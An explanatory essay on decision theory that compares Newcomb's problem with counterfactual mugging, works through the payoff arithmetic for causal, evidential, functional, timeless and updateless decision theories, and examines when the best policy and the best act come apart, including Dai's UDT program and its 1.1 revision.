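# Counterfactual mugging and the conditions under which a predictor offers the bet

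## Newcomb's problem, and the difference between an act and a policy

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. In most textbook problems, the unknown is something like the weather, which does not depend on what anyone expects you to do. A smaller group of problems adds a predictor, an agent that forecasts your choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. The oldest of these is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Counterfactual mugging is a later one. A coin is tossed, and if it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. The dispute about counterfactual mugging uses theories and terms that philosophers first developed for Newcomb's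 problem.

### The two boxes

One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and you keep whatever is inside. Before you came in, the predictor examined you and forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The contents can no longer change. You know all of this except which forecast it made.

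| | Opaque box full (forecast: one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (forecast: two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A few stipulations rule out easy ways to avoid the problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, stipulates that you have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, that you care only about the money and in proportion to its amount, and that there is no later round in which a reputation could help you. Gardner (1974), in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed a restatement by Nozick in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to choose at random.

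The case for two-boxing comes from reading down the columns of the table. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. You gain $1,000 either way, so two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with an imaginary friend who helped prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She knows whether the opaque box is full, but she will signal "both" in either case, so you know her advice without looking at her.

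One-boxers argue from the predictor's record. Nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. If the forecast is very likely to be right and you take only the opaque box, that box is very likely full.

Nozick went through the first 148 letters that readers sent to *Scientific American* about the puzzle. He found 89 in favor of taking one box and 37 in favor of taking both. The writers of the other 22 proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. Neal, writing 57 years after Nozick's paper, finds no consensus among professionals either.

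### How accurate the predictor must be

Write *p* for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that its forecast is right, and take *p* to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Given that you one-box, the opaque box is full with probability *p*, so the expected payoff is

*p* × $1,000,000.

Given that you two-box, you get $1,000 if the forecast was right and $1,001,000 if it was wrong:

*p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000.

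The first figure is larger when *p* × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, that is, when ***p* > 0.5005**. The two arguments therefore conflict when the predictor is more than 0.05 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

Lewis (1979) gave the general formula in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Let *r* be the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one, here 0.001. The conflict arises when the average of the predictor's accuracy for people who take both boxes and its accuracy for people who decline the thousand exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. If a second thousand dollars matters less to you than the first, *r* and the threshold are both somewhat higher.

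The measure of accuracy has to be the average of the predictor's accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers, not its overall success rate. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes, and a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but its accuracy is 1 for two-boxers and 0 for one-boxers, which averages 0.5, and every one-boxer gets nothing. Neal avoids this by stipulating that the predictor is equally accurate for both groups, which keeps the focus on the predictor's skill rather than the proportion of people in each group.

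### What a predictor is

In the problems that follow, a predictor is an agent that reliably forecasts your choice and that you know to be truthful. Many writers call it Omega. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, describes Omega as a visiting alien that has made no mistakes in 67 earlier trials. The problem doesn't require Omega to be an alien or to see the future.

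The simplest case is a chooser that is a program. Anyone who has the code can work out what it will do by reading it or by running a copy on the same input. If the program is deterministic and the input is complete, the copy's output is the program's choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use predictors of this sort, such as a researcher who has obtained an artificial agent's source code. They add that the predictor need not be perfect, and imagine programmers who know an agent's workings well enough to predict it 90% of the time. With Newcomb's payoffs, 90% accuracy would give conditional expected values of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two.

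People are harder to copy, but Lewis pointed out that even a quite poor replica could be used to predict your choice. Another person in the same predicament might be enough like you to serve as one. The forecast could also happen at the same time as your choice or even afterwards, provided that your choice has no effect on it.

To answer philosophers who dismissed the whole problem as science fiction, Neal goes further and describes predictors that could exist now, working from statistical patterns in what an examination and a person's history reveal. One of his conditions is stricter than the bare threshold, because the accuracy must hold given everything *you* know, including what you know about the method. If you knew that the predictor went only by age, and knew which ages it counted as one-boxers, you could work out the forecast yourself, and your choice would give you no further evidence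 about the box. You would then not be facing Newcomb's problem, even if an outside observer recorded 60% accuracy over thousands of trials.

### Three ways to treat the prediction

Dominance reasoning works only if the states are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He is wrong because whether he passes depends on whether he studies. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally independent of your choice but not probabilistically independent of it, so whether dominance reasoning applies depends on which kind of independence it requires.

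**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Let *q* be your probability that the opaque box is full. Your choice cannot alter the contents, so *q* is the same on both lines:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever *q* is. The comparison does not depend on the accuracy *p*, which is why Lewis held that one should take the thousand however reliable the predictor is. Neal also two-boxes against his statistical predictors, but he makes an exception for a predictor that simulates your thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. He concludes that CDT itself then leads to one-boxing. His argument depends on a contested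 view of consciousness, and CDT still recommends two-boxing in the ordinary case.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news, given what you already know. Here the probability of a full box does change from line to line, because one-boxing is evidence of a forecast of one-boxing. At *p* = 0.99:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
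- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent one-boxes. The standard objection is that an act can be good news without producing good results. Nozick's example is a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their middle thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career, but he reasons that choosing it would show that he probably has the gene, so he becomes a baseball player. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the son does can change who his father was. Causal decision theorists think the one-boxer makes the same mistake.

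**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is an attempt to justify one-boxing without also justifying the son's choice of baseball. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever it is computed, including inside the predictor's forecast. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if you suppose that one gives a different answer to a sum, you must also suppose that the other does.

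The calculation runs as follows. Suppose your procedure outputs "one box". Then you take one box, the predictor's model very probably gave the same output, and the box is full with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. Suppose it outputs "both boxes". Then the box is full with probability 0.01, for an expected $11,000. These are EDT's figures, but the reason for letting the forecast vary is different, and the difference shows in the case of the gene. A gene does not compute your decision. An FDT agent therefore holds it fixed while comparing careers, and becomes an academic. (Some defenders of EDT have refined it so that it gives the same answer about the gene, though Yudkowsky and Soares note that such refinements tend to bring back two-boxing as well.)

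FDT has its own problem. If your procedure in fact outputs "one box", then the supposition that it outputs "both boxes" is mathematically false, and nobody has a settled account of what would follow from it. Yudkowsky and Soares take the pattern of dependence as given and admit that finding it from evidence may be the theory's largest open problem. The pattern seems clear enough in Newcomb's problem. But the arithmetic assumes that such dependence should guide choice, so it won't give a causal decision theorist who rejects that assumption a reason to change her mind.

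### Acts, observations and policies

Understanding counterfactual mugging also requires distinguishing an act from a policy, and the difference is easiest to see in an example without a predictor. Suppose you look at the sky each morning and decide whether to carry an umbrella. What you see, cloud or clear sky, is an *observation*. Taking the umbrella or leaving it is an *act*. A *policy* is a complete rule that gives an act for every observation you might make. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) states the same definition formally, as a mapping from observable histories to actions. With two observations and two acts, there are four policies.

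Suppose 40% of mornings are cloudy. It rains on 75% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones. The nuisance of carrying an umbrella costs you $1, and getting wet without one costs you $5. The *prior value* of a policy is its expected payoff, calculated before you look at the sky.

| Policy | Prior value |
|---|---|
| Take it only when cloudy | −$0.70 |
| Always take it | −$1.00 |
| Never take it | −$1.80 |
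| Take it only when clear | −$2.10 |

The top line is 0.4 × (−$1) for cloudy mornings plus 0.6 × 0.1 × (−$5) for clear ones. *Policy-level choice* means choosing a policy from such a table and then following it.

You could also look at the sky before deciding. Before you look, your probability of rain is 36%. If you see cloud, you replace it with 75%, the probability of rain conditional on cloud, which is called *updating*. Leaving the umbrella now costs $3.75 in expectation and taking it costs $1, so you take it. If the sky is clear, leaving it costs 50 cents in expectation, so you leave it. Choosing the act with the best expected result given everything you now know is called *act-level choice*.

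Both methods give the same behaviour because the prior value of a policy is a sum of two terms, one for cloudy mornings and one for clear mornings. What you would do on a cloudy morning does not affect what you lose on a clear one, so improving each term separately improves the sum. Nearly all ordinary problems have this structure, so few people need to ask which method they are using.

In Newcomb's problem the question cannot arise in this form, because you see nothing relevant before you choose. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) states the problem so that the agent knows the set-up but not which prediction the predictor made. A policy assigns acts to observations, so without an informative observation it is just a single act, "take one box" or "take both". Yudkowsky and Soares include a node for the agent's observation in their diagram of the problem and remark that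 it goes unused. The theories differ only in whether they treat the prediction as varying with the choice. EDT and FDT let it vary, for different reasons, and CDT holds it fixed.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers what an agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier moment, and gives one-boxing as the best such commitment in Newcomb's problem. Even a CDT agent would make this commitment before the predictor examines it, because a binding commitment at that stage would *cause* the predictor to forecast one-boxing. Once the boxes are filled, the same agent takes both. This apparent gap between policy and act arises because the agent can no longer affect the contents of the opaque box, not because it has learned anything about them. The paper notes that CDT's earlier verdict depends on which earlier moment one picks and on how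 the predictor works. If the examination alone fixes the forecast, a CDT agent would turn down a commitment offered an hour later, because it would come too late to change the forecast.

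## Counterfactual mugging stated exactly, and how it differs from Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem you learn nothing relevant before you choose, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act. Counterfactual mugging adds an observation, the result of a coin toss. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin landed tails, then asks you for $100. It adds that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You must decide whether to pay.

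Omega follows two rules, and changing either one changes the problem. The *offer rule* determines whether Omega asks you to pay, which here depends only on the coin. The *reward rule* determines whether Omega pays you. Omega never pays on tails, and on heads it pays only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails.

### What the stipulations rule out

Nesov attaches several conditions to the story, and each removes an easy reason for paying or for refusing.

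You know that Omega is completely honest, so it really did toss the coin and would have given you the $10,000. Without this condition, you would have good reason to treat the request as a swindle. One reader illustrated this by posting a comment as Omega, saying that the coin had landed tails and asking everyone on the forum for $100, and another reader replied that they didn't believe it.

Omega can also work out what you would do if it asked, even when it never asks. It needs this ability when the coin lands heads, because it then has to decide whether to reward you for a choice you will never face. If it had a copy of you, it could ask the copy.

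Your choice has no other consequences and you will never see Omega again, so gratitude, reputation and future business give you no reason to pay. A more ordinary story from the comments shows why this matters. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery for $100, and it loses. One reader thought that you should plainly pay him back. Another objected that Bob is a friend and that the $100 is an investment in the friendship. A further objection was that your winnings did not depend on whether you would have repaid Bob for a losing ticket. In counterfactual mugging, the prize does depend on whether you would pay after losing, and there is no friendship to keep up.

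You did not know about the game until the coin had landed. With advance notice, you could have signed a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and you refuse. On tails, your choice would then be to lose $100 or $1,000, so you should pay even according to CDT. Without that contract, only your own reasoning can lead you to hand over the money.

Nesov's remaining condition is that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches of reality. These branches come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in a different branch. If such an event decided the toss, someone with your memories would be in a heads branch, and you might pay for that person's sake. Nesov's condition ensures that no sizeable share of the branches contains the $10,000.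 The probability of one half therefore describes your inability to tell, before the toss, how the coin would land, rather than any randomness in the coin.

### Where the problem came from

A commenter under Nesov's post pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already reported a very similar case in 2007. It came from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god every day. She may give a beggar a penny. A god gives her a gold coin, but only if she would have given a penny had she met a beggar instead. Von Korff advised planning all your future decisions to maximize expected utility as judged now, and then sticking to the plan. The traveller should therefore give the penny even when she can see that she has met a beggar.

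In von Korff's case, though, the meetings recur, so a traveller who habitually gives can expect gold on other days. Von Korff remarked that if people had no other way of getting food, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread. Nesov's case has only one meeting, which removes that incentive.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, restated the problem with larger sums. His Omega asks for $1,000 on heads and pays $1,000,000 on tails, though swapping heads and tails makes no difference to the problem. Omega also says that it settled on these terms before it tossed the coin, which bears on what you should believe about the other outcome. Yudkowsky at first credited the problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, but later added a correction explaining that Nesov had invented this version independently and that Drescher's book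 contains a related problem about a transparent box.

### What paying is worth before and after the toss

Only one situation calls for a decision, the one in which Omega asks you for money. There are therefore just two policies to compare. With a perfect predictor their payoffs are:

| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
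| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The prior value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. With Yudkowsky's sums it would be $499,500. Paying can be the better policy even if the coin is not fair. With stakes of $10,000 and $100 and a 1% chance of heads, paying would still have a prior value of $1.

But Omega has now told you that the coin landed tails. You can cross out the heads column, which leaves a choice between −$100 and $0. Act-level choice therefore leads you to refuse, while policy-level choice leads you to pay. Unlike in the umbrella example, what you do after one observation affects what you receive after the other, because your answer on tails helps determine your payoff on heads.

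The prediction does not have to be perfect. Let *p* again be the predictor's accuracy, the same for payers and refusers. If your policy is to pay, you lose $100 on tails, and on heads you receive $10,000 whenever the forecast is right:

0.5 × *p* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000 × *p* − $50.

If your policy is to refuse, you lose nothing on tails, and on heads you receive $10,000 only when Omega wrongly takes you for a payer:

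0.5 × (1 − *p*) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000 × *p*.

The policy of paying is worth more than the policy of refusing when $10,000 × *p* exceeds $5,050, that is, when *p* > 0.505. At *p* = 0.505, both policies are worth $2,475. At *p* = 0.9, the policy of paying is worth $4,450 and refusing is worth $500.

Lewis's formula for Newcomb's problem, (1 + *r*)/2, gives the same threshold if *r* is the payment divided by the prize, here 0.01. With Yudkowsky's amounts, the threshold is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. So before the toss, the calculation for paying is the same as the one for taking one box.

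After tails, the match disappears. Paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing, whether Omega is infallible or guessing.

### What the theories recommend

**CDT refuses to pay** because the only effect of paying is that you have $100 less. Your payment cannot change how the coin landed, and on tails there is no prize to win or lose. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would commit itself before Omega made its prediction if it could, but here it gets no advance notice.

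**EDT refuses as well.** This may come as a surprise, since EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and does so on the strength of the very connection between choice and forecast that counterfactual mugging also contains. Once you know that the coin landed tails, however, EDT compares the following:

- Pay: −$100 + (probability of the prize, given tails and that you pay) × $10,000 = −$100
- Refuse: (probability of the prize, given tails and that you refuse) × $10,000 = $0

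Both probabilities are zero. Paying is still evidence that Omega would have predicted payment if the coin had landed heads. But you know it landed tails, so this evidence no longer raises the amount you expect to receive. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, you have not seen inside the opaque box. An EDT agent therefore refuses to pay because it has updated on tails. If it chose a policy before the toss, it would prefer to pay.

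*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that EDT and CDT, as usually formulated, both reason from the situation as the agent has observed it, so both can reject an act that looks poor by itself but belongs to the best policy. The paper adds that each theory has an updateless version, which makes the choices that the agent's past self would have agreed to commit to. An updateless EDT agent would evaluate paying as if the coin still had a 50% chance of landing either way, so it would pay. Whether a theory updates is therefore separate from whether it is evidential or causal, and Newcomb's problem alone does not show this distinction.

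**Timeless decision theory (TDT)**, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, is harder to place. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, gives it the same basic rule as FDT, to choose as though you controlled the output of your computation wherever it runs. It therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky's longer paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, confirms, and you might expect it to pay here too. The obstacle lies in its formula for the value of an act *A*, which adds up, over every possible outcome *O*,

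Utility(*O*) × *P*(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe).

The boxed arrow stands for "if this were so, that would follow", and the vertical bar means "given". On the plain reading, your knowledge of the rest of the universe includes the fact that the coin landed tails. Given tails, every outcome in which you receive the prize has probability zero, whichever output you suppose. Supposing that you pay changes Omega's forecast, but the forecast has no effect when the coin lands tails.

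Yudkowsky had seen the difficulty before he published that formula. In his July 2009 post he called paying the only *reflectively consistent* answer, meaning that an agent that expected many such problems would rewrite itself to pay. But he conceded, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." He explained that by the time Omega asks, he already knows he will not get the million. He seemed to want to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, and then to carry out that decision even though he did know. He had no good formal account of how the choice he would make in one state of knowledge could settle his choice in another, and he was clear that his informal argument for paying was no substitute for an algorithm. A month later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he still listed open problems that TDT did not solve, though he thought Nesov and Wei Dai might have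 solved one of them.

Others have doubted that TDT has to refuse. In *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010), a short forum thread, one reply calls the theory underspecified and reports a claim by Nesov that you can set it up by hand to pay, while noting that others are sceptical. You do this by changing the diagram of what depends on what. According to a comment under *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, you can add the heads outcome explicitly, so that the diagram shows what the agent cares about and no longer only what is real. The same discussion includes the complaint that TDT does not reach this answer naturally. That seems fair, because anyone who draws the diagram this way has already decided that the heads outcome should count, which was the point in dispute.

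A UDT agent pays when the coin lands tails. Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), a few weeks after Yudkowsky's list of unsolved problems. The agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure returned "pay" on being told that the coin had landed tails. It does this across all the possible worlds it cares about, including those its observations have ruled out. In the tails world it would lose $100. In the heads world Omega would probably predict that it would pay and give it $10,000. Each world keeps its original weight of one half, so with a perfect predictor the expected gain from paying is $4,950.

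Dai wrote the problem out as a short computer program and did not require a perfect Omega. Returning "pay" only has to make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. With the amounts of money in Nesov's version, the increase must be more than one percentage point. If Omega is right with probability *p*, it predicts payment with probability *p* for a payer and 1 − *p* for a refuser. The difference, 2*p* − 1, exceeds 0.01 when *p* exceeds 0.505.

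Updateless decision theory gets its name from this treatment of observations. Soares and Fallenstein use "updateless" for agents that pick a policy before they update on what they see. Dai's original version picks an output for the particular input received, while later versions pick a whole policy. The two procedures give the same result when only one input calls for a decision.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, put UDT's recommendation more simply, as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do. They add that this makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, whereas a realistic agent sometimes has to think of new possibilities. This limitation applies fairly directly to counterfactual mugging, because you had never heard of the game until Omega described it. The earlier self in the calculation is therefore an idealized one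 who already has the rules of the game in mind and lacks only the result of the toss.

### A card game with the same structure

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent game for two people, neither of whom has superhuman powers. The version with Omega can look like an artificial trap.

Alice and Bob play a game once. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's own penalties are set so that he does best by stating his true belief. He is in the next room and cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

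Suppose Alice draws a Low card. Showing it is better for her in this case, because Bob's probability is then 0 and she loses nothing. If she is a person who never shows her card, Bob's probability is 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. But if she is a person who shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so she loses a whole dollar when she draws a High card. Showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for always hiding her card.

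The Low card corresponds to tails. Alice gives up 25 cents by keeping it hidden because the same habit would have saved her 75 cents if she had drawn a High card. She never receives that saving in the round where she gives up the 25 cents. Bob's understanding of Alice plays the role of Omega's forecast, and a friend might know her well enough to fill that role. The stakes are three to one, compared with a hundred to one in Nesov's version, but Alice faces the same conflict between the act that is best now and the policy that was best beforehand.

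### The two problems compared

A two-boxer needs a dominance argument because she does not know whether the opaque box is full. A person who refuses to pay Omega does not need one, because he knows how the coin landed and prefers $0 to losing $100.

The one-boxer's appeal to the predictor's record is weaker in counterfactual mugging, because nobody whom Omega asks for $100 gains money by paying. Payers do better as a group only if you count the ones whose coin landed heads. Out of 1,000 payers facing a perfect predictor, about 500 would receive $10,000 and about 500 would lose $100, but if Omega is asking you for money, you already know that your coin landed tails.

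The two problems also differ in how easily an observer can check Omega's forecasts. In Newcomb's problem, Omega forecasts a choice that you then make, so an observer can count its mistakes. When the coin lands heads in counterfactual mugging, Omega forecasts your answer to a request it never makes, so an observer can't see whether the forecast was right. Evidence of its accuracy would have to come from elsewhere, such as forecasts it recorded before asking people whose coins landed tails.

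| | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| What you observe before choosing | Nothing that reveals the forecast | That the coin landed tails |
| What Omega predicts | Which boxes you will take | Whether you would pay if the coin landed tails |
| Where the reward falls | In the situation in which you choose | On heads, when Omega does not ask you to choose |
| Whether you can still gain when you choose | Yes, the opaque box may hold $1,000,000 | No, the best remaining result is to lose nothing |
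| Accuracy above which the predicted-for policy is better beforehand | 0.5005 | 0.505 |
| How the theories divide | CDT takes both boxes; EDT, TDT and UDT take one | CDT and EDT refuse; UDT pays; TDT refuses on its plain reading, though some dispute this |

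## When the best policy and the best act come apart

Act-level and policy-level choice give the same answer about whether to carry an umbrella, but different answers about whether to give Omega $100. The two methods must agree whenever two conditions hold, and counterfactual mugging violates one of those conditions. This analysis is worked out from the definitions, not taken from the literature.

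### Two conditions for agreement

Let π stand for a policy and *o* for an observation you might make. The prior value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ *P*(*o* | π) × *u*(*o*, π), summed over all the observations *o*.

*P*(*o* | π) is the probability that someone with policy π will observe *o*, and *u*(*o*, π) is that person's expected payoff after observing *o*. The −$0.70 for taking an umbrella only when it is cloudy was a sum of this kind, with one term for cloudy mornings and one for clear ones.

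The umbrella problem meets both conditions:

1. **Fixed chances.** The probability of each observation is the same whatever your policy is. Cloudy mornings are no more common for people who carry umbrellas.
2. **Separate payoffs.** Your expected payoff after an observation depends on your policy only through the act that the policy gives for that observation. What you would have done under a cloudy sky makes no difference to how wet you get on a clear day.

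If both conditions hold, the formula becomes

V(π) = Σ *P*(*o*) × *u*(*o*, π(*o*)),

where π(*o*) is the act that the policy gives for *o*. Each act now appears in exactly one term, and its probability is a fixed number. You can therefore get the largest total by making each term as large as possible. The act that does this for a given observation is the one with the best expected payoff once you have made that observation, which is the act that act-level choice selects.

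The argument assumes that you calculate expected payoffs the same way before and after observing. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't, so its best commitment and its best act can differ even though it has observed nothing informative.

In counterfactual mugging, your policy doesn't affect your chance of being asked to pay, because Omega asks everyone whose coin lands tails, whatever it predicts about them. But your payoff on heads depends on what you would do on tails, even though you have nothing to decide on heads. With a perfect predictor, switching from refusing to paying lowers the tails term of your expected value by $50 and raises the heads term by $5,000. If you evaluate only the act once you know that the coin landed tails, you leave out the heads term.

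This classification treats the result of the coin toss as the observation and the prize as part of the payoff. If you also counted "Omega hands me $10,000" as an observation, its probability would depend on your policy, and you could describe the same game as one without fixed chances. But you have to decide after observing that the coin landed tails, and the probability of that observation is one half on either description.

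If the offer depends on an agent's predicted choice, the agent's policy affects the probability of receiving it. In the counterfactual blackmail that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a threat reaches only an agent that would give in to it. Once the threat arrives, the agent's loss depends only on what it then does, but its policy helps determine whether the threat arrives. Giving in may therefore minimize the agent's loss after a threat, even though a policy of giving in is bad because it makes the threat more probable.

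Violating a condition makes disagreement possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose Omega's accuracy in counterfactual mugging is only 0.502. Your payoff on heads still depends slightly on what you would do on tails, so the payoffs are not separate. But the policy of paying is worth $2,460 and the policy of refusing is worth $2,490, so you refuse whether you choose the best policy or the best act.

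### Selecting a policy and then following it

Soares and Fallenstein call policy-level choice *policy selection*. The agent lists the possible policies, picks the best one, and uses its observation only to look up the act that this policy gives. The procedure requires the possible observations and actions to be specified beforehand, which Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge is a separate problem.

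They trace the idea to the philosophers David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for making decisions by choosing a global policy, and Christopher Meacham, who proposed a procedure similar to UDT in 2010.

They also argue that policy selection does better whenever the two methods disagree. An agent that selects policies can always behave as if it were choosing act by act, because doing so is one of the policies available to it, but an agent that chooses act by act can't always imitate the best policy. This is right as a claim about prior value, since the best available policy is at least as good as any other. But the argument alone doesn't give someone who has seen tails a reason to keep caring about prior value, so a person who refuses to pay Omega can accept all of it.

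### Dai's program

Policy selection alone leaves open how to work out what a policy would lead to when part of the world contains a prediction of you. Dai's answer in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is to describe the world as a computer program that contains the agent's decision algorithm, which he calls *S*. With heads and tails swapped to match the usage above, and a few names simplified, his program for counterfactual mugging is:

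```
World(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("tails") == "give $100":
            balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "tails") == "give $100":
            balance = balance + 10000
```

The first line specifies the program's only input, the result of the toss. The second gives the agent $100 to start with so that it can pay.

The next three lines cover tails. The program runs *S* on the input "tails", which stands for everything the agent remembers and perceives when Omega makes its request. If *S* returns "give $100", the balance falls to $0. Otherwise it stays at $100.

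The last three lines cover heads. Here the program runs Omega's prediction procedure on the code of *S* and the input "tails", which *S* would have received if the coin had landed the other way. *S* itself makes no decision. If the predicted output is "give $100", the balance rises to $10,100. Otherwise it stays at $100.

The agent's goal is to maximize its average utility across the tails run and the heads run. If utility equals the balance and Omega predicts perfectly, returning "give $100" is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050. Returning anything else is worth $100. The difference is the $4,950 calculated earlier.

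The agent evaluates both runs even though its input is "tails". Dai points out that his theory has no explicit step for updating. The agent may ignore a run of a program only if that run both never calls *S* with the current input and is logically independent of what *S* returns for that input. The heads run never calls *S* with "tails", but Omega's prediction depends on what *S* would return for "tails", so the agent has to keep that run in its calculation.

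When the other runs really are independent, with fixed chances and separate payoffs, the theory gives the same answers as ordinary updating. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. If the first ball is red, the orders of drawing that begin with white can be ignored, because they never produce this input and the agent's response to it can't affect their scores. Among the orders that begin with red, the second ball is red in four cases out of nine, so the agent does best by answering 4/9, which is also the answer updating gives.

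To compare outputs, the agent has to estimate how accurate Omega's prediction procedure is and, more generally, what would follow mathematically if *S* returned one thing or another. Dai left this important part of the theory unspecified, assigning it to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calling the underlying question an open problem. The program specifies exactly where the prediction enters the calculation, but not how an agent could find out that the prediction depends on its choice.

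### Why Dai changed the theory

Dai switched from single outputs to whole policies in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The original theory is now called UDT1 and the corrected one UDT1.1.

His reason was a case with two copies of the same agent. One copy receives the number 1 and the other receives 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and they win a prize only if they choose differently.

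A UDT1 agent that receives the number 1 considers what would follow if it returned A. The other copy runs the same algorithm on an almost identical input, so the agent may well conclude that the other copy would also return A, in which case they would win nothing. The same reasoning applies to B, so both outputs look worthless. If both copies then break the tie in the same way, they win nothing.

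A UDT1.1 agent compares the four mappings from the numbers 1 and 2 to the letters A and B. The two that give both numbers the same letter lose, and the other two, "A for 1 and B for 2" and "B for 1 and A for 2", win. Both copies make this comparison before using their numbers, so they make the same calculation and, with a shared rule for breaking ties, pick the same winning mapping. Each copy then gives the letter that the mapping assigns to its own number.

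McAllister (2011) wrote out both versions formally in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*. Let *E* be a complete history of how all the programs the agent cares about might run, and let *U*(*E*) be the utility of that history. The mathematical intuition *M* assigns probabilities to these histories.

- UDT1, on receiving input *X*, returns the output *Y* that maximizes Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).
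- UDT1.1 finds the mapping *f* that maximizes Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), and then returns *f*(*X*).

The second sum doesn't contain *X*, so an agent that remembers its best mapping never has to repeat the calculation, whatever inputs it receives later.

A UDT1 agent could still win the prize if its mathematical intuition happened to link A on input 1 with B on input 2, but nothing in the theory supplies that link. According to a passage reproduced with *UDT1.01*, a later forum post, Dai had expected that choosing each output well would produce the best overall strategy, because UDT1 already accounts for the connections between copies. The case with two copies gave him an apparent counterexample to that expectation.

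The case of the two copies shows that a UDT1 agent can miss the best policy even though it evaluates its output without updating.

### Choosing a rule is not enough

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by comparing whole policies but updating first. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes this clear with diagrams that represent an agent's decision and its decision rule separately.

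In an ordinary causal graph, each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. A *mechanised* graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, so changing the rule changes both what the agent does and what the predictor forecasts, while changing only the decision doesn't affect the forecast.

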